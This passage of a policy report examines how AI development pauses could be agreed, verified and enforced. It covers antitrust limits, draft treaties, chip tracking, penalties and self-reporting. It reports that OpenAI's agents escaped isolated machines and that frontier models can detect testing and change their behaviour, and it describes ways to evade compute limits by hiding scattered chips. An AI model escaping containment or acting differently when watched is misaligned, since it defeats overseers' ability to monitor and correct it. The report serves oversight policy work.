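| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Nobody, though employees may speak out | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with financial penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
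| Legal requirement | A law backed by fines | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The voluntary version is the easiest for companies to start, but also to ignore. A contract is stronger if breaking it costs a company a large share of its revenue. Alaga and Schuett favour the shared auditor until governments require pausing by law. One auditor would give every company the same tests, but companies may not trust a single organisation with the power to stop their work.

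### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to pause together may break competition law, because a promise among rivals not to train better models could look like an agreement not to compete. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

A good motive may not protect companies that agree to halt together from antitrust law in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

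Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could commit to pausing on its own, without discussing its plans with rivals. They also advise developers not to exchange commercially sensitive information or punish companies that don't take part. If a shared auditor reported failed tests, the developers would not need to contact one another. They might still face antitrust liability. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though it had signed a separate contract with each.

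The government could offer firmer protection. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements under government supervision. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. For an AI pause, the president would first have to determine that there is a possible threat to national defence. Congress could also pass a specific exemption, or require the pause by law so that companies wouldn't need to agree on one.

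### Three plans for governments

Under a conditional treaty, governments would agree now on who could order a halt, but a halt would be ordered only if a danger appeared. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a computing threshold above which auditors would examine a model and its developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The earlier proposals the paper reviews start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

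Governments might find such a treaty easier to sign because it would not stop any work on the first day. But the halt would depend on tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that these cannot certify a model as safe. Governments could also dispute a test result when the halt was most urgent. Scholefield and colleagues discuss reducing such disputes by designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

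*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making forbidden training technically infeasible as well as illegal. Under its "Compute Pause Button", AI chips would have built-in limits on how much computing they could do, or would need a licence to keep working. Governments would track chips from the factory to the user and limit their production and export. These controls could stop a developer that ignored a court order. But many existing chips lack such features, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are not ready.

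The strictest plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. The ban would cover some models already common in 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

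| | Conditional treaty | Compute Pause Button | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Auditors find unacceptable risk | A training run would exceed a computing cap | The ban applies from the start |
| Who or what stops the work | A network of safety institutes | Limits built into chips, and controls on their supply | National governments, with international monitoring |
| Main weakness | Tests may miss the danger | Some of the technology is unfinished | It needs agreement between the United States and China |

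Under the draft treaty, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body could also pause an approved run that showed worrying abilities until it judged the run safe to continue. But the United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so either might cancel an order to pause a run by one of its own companies.

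The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods work, which could take decades. Countries would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a forbidden project in other ways. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

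### Steps taken in 2026

Leading developers have since begun to support a coordinated slowdown. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to temporarily pause or slow frontier development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. By August 2, 1,324 people had signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

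They asked for much less than the signatories of 2023 did. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the request was to prepare for a future slowdown, not to begin one. But some of them run frontier companies or lead their research, so they could help carry it out.

Other remarks by OpenAI's leaders suggest growing support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that it may be necessary to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

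In September, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

The British government has a more modest plan. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

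- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not say what would trigger a halt or who could order one. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes the United States and China, but its declarations are not legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so Britain may have no binding rule if the talks fail.

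### Why large training runs are hard to hide

A joint halt will last only if each side can check that the others have stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors look for large training runs. Looking for dangerous AI itself would be ideal, but the paper explains that scientists understand the dangers too poorly to do that.

Such runs need many specialised chips. The draft treaty measures computing power against Nvidia's H100, which can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the maximum. Ten thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations would take them:

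10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days. The table gives the times for other runs at the same speed per chip:

| Operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A developer in a hurry therefore needs a very large data centre, which uses a lot of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies can see the demand.

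The table also shows that inspectors would have to find smaller sites to enforce a stricter limit. They could concentrate on sites with 10,000 chips or more if the ban were set at 10^26 operations, but would also have to find sites with 1,000 chips if it were set at 10^24.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Inspectors could start with the chips' sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced to the companies that own them. Further tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each if anyone could acquire and power them all. According to the paper, a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but one can't be ruled out.

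The draft treaty would require governments to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and move it to a declared facility. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could then compare the serial numbers of the chips in a data centre with those on the register.

A complete list of chips would not show what they were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the search for undeclared chips from checks on declared ones. Suppose a company reports that it uses a data centre only to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the recorded work on computers they trust and see whether the results match. They could then use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. If the records covered only 60 percent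 of it, the company would have to account for the rest. Devices on the cables between chips could provide another check.

Companies would resist inspections that exposed their models or customers' data. Baker and colleagues want the monitoring equipment to analyse this information without revealing it, but much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. They expect cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

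Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work need less preparation. A large training run involves many people, and any of them might report it. The chance of a report depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. But a government running a secret project could choose its staff carefully and threaten anyone who talked.

### Ways to get around a computing limit

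Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and 10,000 chips could train it in 32 days instead of 289. A single discovery can speed this up, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did when it cut the required computing by a factor of about seven.

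Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, so the draft treaty also restricts research. This restriction would be hard to enforce because a researcher can test some ideas on a few chips and share them in a conversation. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and watch for signs of forbidden work.

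A developer could also scatter its chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* examines an evader who hides groups of 16 chips at 130 ordinary sites, such as factories. About 235,000 sites use enough power to hide such a group. Inspectors choosing sites at random would need about 5,400 inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group, or about 2,700 a year over the two years the paper allows for a secret run.

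A large international agency could do this if its inspectors can enter private buildings and recognise two AI servers. The scattered chips would be a threat in the meantime, because at the speed assumed above, 130 groups could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in two years, 50 times the draft treaty's limit. Slow connections between the sites would reduce that figure.

Developers can also improve models they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft treaty would limit further training of such models to 10^23 operations. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, could perform that many in about six months. A training halt also lets companies run more copies of an existing model and give them more tools.

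### Whether a halt would hand China the lead

If only American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up. Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the same level in about six months. A pause of several weeks would shorten that lead only slightly, but a pause of a year could eliminate it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than six months, although waiting after every new model could add up to more.

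Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that this concern was overblown. They expected pauses to be short and US export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. They also thought Chinese companies would hesitate to build powerful language models for fear of their government. That last reason has not held up, since Chinese companies have built capable models such as Kimi K2.7. The chip shortage is a better argument, but it weakens as algorithms improve.

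A halt that also bound China would avoid the problem if China complied. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in the United States and China seem to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. Competition is therefore an obstacle, but China's government also has a reason to want limits on American developers. It might accept limits on Chinese developers if it could verify that the Americans were complying.

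The history of arms control supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals under the 1991 START treaty, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. But the Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme, in violation of a treaty that had no inspection system. An AI treaty without inspections would encourage the same kind of cheating.

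Even with inspections, a secret project could continue. It would probably be slower than an open one, because it would have fewer chips and could not recruit freely. With 10,000 hidden chips, it would need 289 days for a training run that a company with 100,000 chips could finish in a month. But during a halt it would have no competition, and it could start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

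Scher and colleagues doubt that any government had a large secret AI facility when they wrote, but think some governments may build them as they recognise AI's military value. If so, a treaty becomes harder to verify the longer governments wait to agree one. They also accept that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and abandoning the treaty to race against it.

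### Whether progress would speed up afterwards

A halt on large training runs might only store up progress. Alaga and Schuett warn that researchers could keep improving their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when the halt ended. Developers could also keep buying chips.

If algorithms became three times as efficient during a year-long halt and developers' computing power quadrupled, the first large training run afterwards would use 12 times as much effective computing power as one before the halt. Without the halt, developers would probably have reached that level through several intermediate models, each giving safety researchers a chance to notice new dangers.

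In this example, the developers end up no further ahead than they would have been without the halt. They could get further ahead only if the halt made them improve their algorithms faster, for instance by freeing researchers and chips for experiments on small models. The halt could also slow this work, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers need large training runs to find out which.

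The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. Limits on algorithm research and chip purchases would reduce it but would be more expensive and harder to enforce. Governments could instead lift the halt gradually, for example by letting developers triple the size of their largest run every six months if the previous model passed its tests. This would restore some intermediate steps, although the developer with the most chips would have a strong reason to demand a faster schedule.

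## How the cases compare

No measure now in force fully answers the five questions from the opening section, although some proposals do as written. The table applies those questions to the nine cases and adds columns for whether anyone can stop training and how long action took. In the biology row, which covers the 1974 deferral, "training" means the research itself.

| Case | Duty | Who can detect a breach | Who rules on it | What follows | What ends it | Can it stop training? | How long action took |
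|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology deferral (voluntary, 1974–75) | Put off two types of experiment | Colleagues | Nobody | Loss of colleagues' trust | Agreement on safety rules | Yes, the research itself | About a year from working technique to halt |
| White House and Seoul pledges (voluntary) | Test models, publish a framework and, under Seoul, stop if risks are too high | Outside researchers, from public documents | Nobody | Bad publicity | Not specified | Only if the company stops itself | Days to two years for outside scorecards |
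| Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | At first, pause if safeguards lag; now, delay in two situations | Anthropic, its staff and some reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic delays its own work | Mostly Anthropic's own judgement | Yes, by Anthropic | The original rule forced no pause in 29 months |
| SB 53 (in force) | Follow one's own framework and report certain incidents | Mainly the developer and its staff | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | No halt to end | No | No known fine in 11 months |
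| California's lawsuit (pending) | Do not mislead the public or create a nuisance | Victims and state investigators | A court | Up to $2,500 per violation, surrender of profits, court orders | Terms the judge sets | Perhaps, by injunction | Four months to sue; no ruling yet |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The AI Office, which can inspect models | The Commission, subject to the EU's court | Up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the EU market | Not specified | No explicit power | No known fine in four months |
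| US order on Anthropic's models (lifted) | None set in advance | Amazon's researchers found the flaw | Commerce Department | A licence for any foreign user | Negotiation | No | Three days after release; access returned 19 days later |
| New laws (**proposals**) | Pass outside tests, wait before using new models for research, or limit research computing | Evaluators inside or outside the company | An agency or court | Release bans, daily fines and, in some plans, training bans | The developer fixes the problem or a set period passes | In some plans | Untested |
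| Joint halts (**proposals**) | Stop if a model fails a test or a training run exceeds a limit | A shared auditor or inspectors | The auditor, a regulator or a treaty body | Contract penalties, chip limits or sanctions | A safety threshold or scientific consensus | Yes | Untested |

### Precise duties

Developers and governments have found it easier to agree on loose duties than on precise ones. CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI and found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while those closer to industry practice became law. None of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. SB 53 also became weaker before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers also no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models used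 internally, and could send the state confidential summaries.

But developers seem to resist rules that could keep a model off the market more than they resist exact ones, so precision may not have been the main obstacle. SB 1047's vague ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk failed, while SB 53's exact 24-hour deadline for emergencies survived. The European code is even more exact, with deadlines from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health.

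The 1974 letter is a counterexample, because it named particular experiments and scientists still complied. But they had little to sell at that stage and could continue most of their other work. Illinois is a better test because it adopted a precise and fairly expensive duty, the annual audit, over the objections of much of the industry. However, a bad audit does not by itself stop a release.

### Who holds the evidence

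Developers hold most, but not all, of the evidence of their own breaches. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the criminological term "dark figure", meaning offences missing from official records, to AI incidents. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the training or test runs behind two reported cases. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. The earliest known activity by the agents was in May until Transluce, an AI research group, found activity from March, and possibly from November 2025.

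Outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July attack, which had damaged Hugging Face's own systems, and Amazon's researchers found the way around the filters on Fable, which was on sale. When a company skips an internal test, outsiders have no damaged systems or product to examine.

A regulator can also require a developer to hand over evidence before selling a product. Rost rates accountability as strong in the US Food and Drug Administration's system for medical devices, which combines review before sale with a public database of problems and the power to order recalls. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. Most did one narrow task, such as reading a type of scan, and none used generative AI. Rost doubts that disclosure works as well for frontier models, which can detect when they are being tested and change their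 behaviour.

### Release, training and restarts

Governments have more power over releases than over training. A release is public and usually involves a sale, which trade and consumer laws already cover, while training happens in private and may harm nobody outside the company. CSIS reports that the lawmakers who negotiated the EU's AI Act never considered a mandatory power to shut models down.

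The companies' own rules are the main exception. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, after its two-week pause in other training had ended. OpenAI's framework provides for such halts, but no American law gave an official the power to order one.

OpenAI also decided when to restart training, but it paused again in late September because the upgrades it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes new offline training environments and how its agents broke out of isolated machines when OpenAI had them attack its defences. The post gives outsiders something to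 check, but it came three weeks after OpenAI had reportedly resumed training.

Few schemes define a restart condition, partly because nobody has a test that can prove a model safe. Most of the proposals that do define one choose a condition that doesn't require such proof. A 90-day wait ends whether or not the model is safe, and a developer that failed to publish a report can meet the condition by publishing it. Officials may also prefer to leave the terms open, since a company that doesn't know what will satisfy them is likely to offer more. Even if officials can't yet define an adequate safeguard, they could still name the person who decides and set a deadline for the decision.

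The fastest government action in the table needed the fewest people to agree. But acting quickly does not always require an official with sweeping powers. The biologists of 1974 stopped without an official order, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training within weeks of their incidents.

### What the penalties would cost

The next table compares four penalties for a hypothetical developer that earns $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day. The withdrawal takes products that earn half the developer's revenue off the market for 19 days, which is how long Anthropic's two models were unavailable. The last two columns show each cost multiplied by the chance that the authorities detect a breach and impose the penalty.

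| Penalty | Full cost | Expected cost at 10% | Expected cost at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | $250 | $1,250 |
| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $900 million | $90 million | $450 million |
| 19-day withdrawal | About $780 million | $78 million | $390 million |

This developer earns $1 million about every 18 minutes, so a single SB 53 fine would be negligible. Whether the larger penalties would change its behaviour depends on how much it saves by breaking the rule. According to Forlini, OpenAI estimated that its new security controls would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. If the hypothetical developer spends $2 billion a year on those parts, similar controls would cost it $400 million. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of either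 the EU fine or the withdrawal would be much lower than that. At 50 percent, compliance would be cheaper than the expected fine, but slightly more expensive than the expected cost of withdrawal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example from India's data protection law. A company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Breaking the law is cheaper only if there is less than a 2.9 percent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

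That conclusion applies only partly to frontier AI, where safeguards can cost far more relative to the penalty. If a developer saves $400 million by skipping safeguards and the fine is $900 million, the chance of punishment has to exceed 44 percent to deter it. A reputational loss of another $1 billion would lower that threshold to 21 percent, which would still be hard for an understaffed agency to achieve.

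### Why a withdrawal may cost less than it seems

The $780 million figure counts lost sales, which probably overstates the developer's loss. Some customers would switch to its older models, as Anthropic's customers could in June. The developer would also save the cost of running the withdrawn products, and could use the idle chips for research. If half the lost sales moved to its other products and it saved 40 percent of the rest in running costs, its loss would be about $234 million. But a customer who moved to a rival during those 19 days might never come back.

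A withdrawal also deters less if it can happen to a developer that has followed the rules. There was no known finding that Anthropic had broken a commitment before the June order. If a careless developer had a 10 percent chance of such an order and a careful one had 5 percent, being careful would reduce expected lost sales by only $39 million. A fine that requires proof of a breach avoids this problem if courts make few mistakes.

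### How courts count violations

The smallest penalty in the comparison, $2,500 per violation, could add up to the largest. It would equal the EU fine at 360,000 violations. A developer with millions of users could reach that number with one false claim if a court counted each misleading message as a separate violation.

According to McConnell (2022), the presiding judge on appeal, the trial judge in the Johnson & Johnson case counted 153,351 violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the state's false advertising law. The appeals court removed the penalties for sales visits, sponsored meals and health fairs because California had not shown that what the sales staff said there was likely to deceive doctors. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, this eliminated 33,565 violations and reduced the $344 million penalty by $42 million.

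The company argued that it lacked fair notice that it could owe so much. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, almost seven years after California sued, and left open that constitutional question, which a developer could raise again.

SB 53 has the same uncertainty. A developer that left out 30 promised safeguards for 30 days could face a maximum fine of $30 million if a court counted each missing safeguard as one violation, or $900 million if it counted a new violation for each safeguard every day.

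### What changes companies' conduct

Research on corporate crime gives little support to relying on larger fines alone. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies. It found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, but the results for punitive sanctions, such as fines and arrests, were too mixed to support a conclusion. Regulatory policies, such as inspections, had a modest but consistent effect on individuals and mixed effects on companies. Using several measures together had a small but consistent effect on both.

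In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey and Simpson combined 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly deterred companies when used alone, though not in every type of study. They recommend consistent inspections along with cooperation or education, and expect a mixture of measures to have the largest effect.

These two reviews share several authors and cover much of the same research, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Simpson and colleagues rated the evidence as low in quality and found that older studies, which may have had weaker designs, were more likely to report an effect. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) drew on the same project in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* to warn against pooling studies of something as loosely defined as corporate crime. A factory deciding whether to exceed a pollution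 limit may respond to different pressures than an AI company in close competition with its rivals does.

Better evidence for inspections comes from California's workplace safety agency, which selects some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspected workplaces later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than similar uninspected ones. Injuries are easier to count than unsafe AI training practices, but the result supports increasing the chance of detection.

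The case for personal liability rests more on reasoning than on data. An executive who launches a model early may get the credit while shareholders pay the fine, and a personal penalty would remove that advantage. The Florida Attorney General is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable in the state's lawsuit over ChatGPT. Simpson and colleagues report an inconclusive result, but they group arrests with fines and the likelihood of prosecution, so it does not show whether punishing individuals works better than punishing the company. Executives who fear a lawsuit may also ask their staff to write less down.

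Raising the chance of detection therefore has the best support of the three, especially when combined with other measures. A developer can also influence the chance of detection more easily than the other two, because it can choose to test less.

### How penalties can discourage testing

Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 100 times in a year. One monitors 20 percent of its tests and discovers 20 incidents, while the other monitors 80 percent and discovers 80. If a regulator fined them $1 million for every incident they reported, the second developer would pay four times as much because it monitored more of its tests.

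SB 53 does not fine a developer merely for having an incident, but it still gives developers an incentive not to look for or report incidents, though a weaker one than such a fine would. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, starts the reporting deadline when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never looks has nothing to report. It also has no clause barring the attorney general from using a report as evidence of another violation.

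Fear of liability can also stop companies from learning from their failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of their negligence. AI developers may do the same after seeing California use OpenAI's own reports against it.

Competition gives developers another reason to stay silent. A developer that warns about a dangerous ability also reveals that it has made progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory deciding whether to issue such a warning and a rival deciding whether to bring forward its next research investment. In the model, if the danger is a strong enough sign of progress, the warning sometimes makes the rival invest sooner, even though it also helps others defend themselves.

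In Ding's model, paying laboratories to report more would produce more warnings, but could also make each one more likely to speed up the rival. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reason to issue them is to prevent one. Payment gives it another reason, so its warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce that risk. Confidential reports to a regulator would reveal less to rivals, but people who need to repair vulnerable software would have to learn of the danger some other way.

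### Leniency for self-reporting

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) outlines a policy under which developers could receive reduced penalties, or none, if they discovered a violation through an audit, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. Some serious violations, and those committed in bad faith, would not qualify. Under a similar policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine for a company that meets the conditions, but can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule.

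The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. If the full fine is $900 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, staying silent has an expected cost of $90 million. A developer that cares only about money will report only if reporting costs less than that, so halving the fine to $450 million would not be enough. But with such a large discount, the fine also does less to deter the original violation.

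Heavier penalties for concealment can solve both problems. If a developer that hid the breach owed $1.8 billion, staying silent would cost it an expected $180 million. The regulator could charge $170 million after a prompt report, and reporting would still cost the developer less than silence. The breach would also cost it more than the original $90 million. In the EU, this would require a higher maximum fine. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, the same as for failing to follow the framework, so concealing one incident might add only $1 million to what the developer owes.

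Leniency for self-reporting suits accidents better than deliberate violations. Under a policy like the Environmental Protection Agency's, a developer that saved $400 million by leaving out its security controls would have to repay that sum even if it reported the violation. If the chance of detection were 10 percent, it would rather stay silent, even if concealment doubled the fine. A developer whose monitoring failed by accident may have saved almost nothing, so waiving the punitive part of the fine gives it a good reason to report the failure.

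Competition authorities have long offered leniency to cartel members that confess. This works partly because each member knows that another might confess first and escape punishment. An AI developer that skipped a test usually has no partner that could report it, but its employees can play a similar role if the law protects them, because managers who expect someone to talk have more reason to report first.

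Regulators could also keep learning from incidents separate from punishing them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends an easy, anonymised way to report incidents voluntarily to a government database. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, who may notice failures that developers missed. *Deviant Machines* adds that a good system would count the cases that safeguards contained. Otherwise the record would include an agent that escaped but leave out the 50 that a filter stopped, and nobody could tell how well the filter worked.

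None of these measures would work against a developer that avoided all testing, since it could not confess to or conceal a problem it never found. The law would have to require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring, and penalise a developer for not doing it even if nothing went wrong. An auditor could check compliance fairly easily from the company's records, without deciding whether the model was dangerous.
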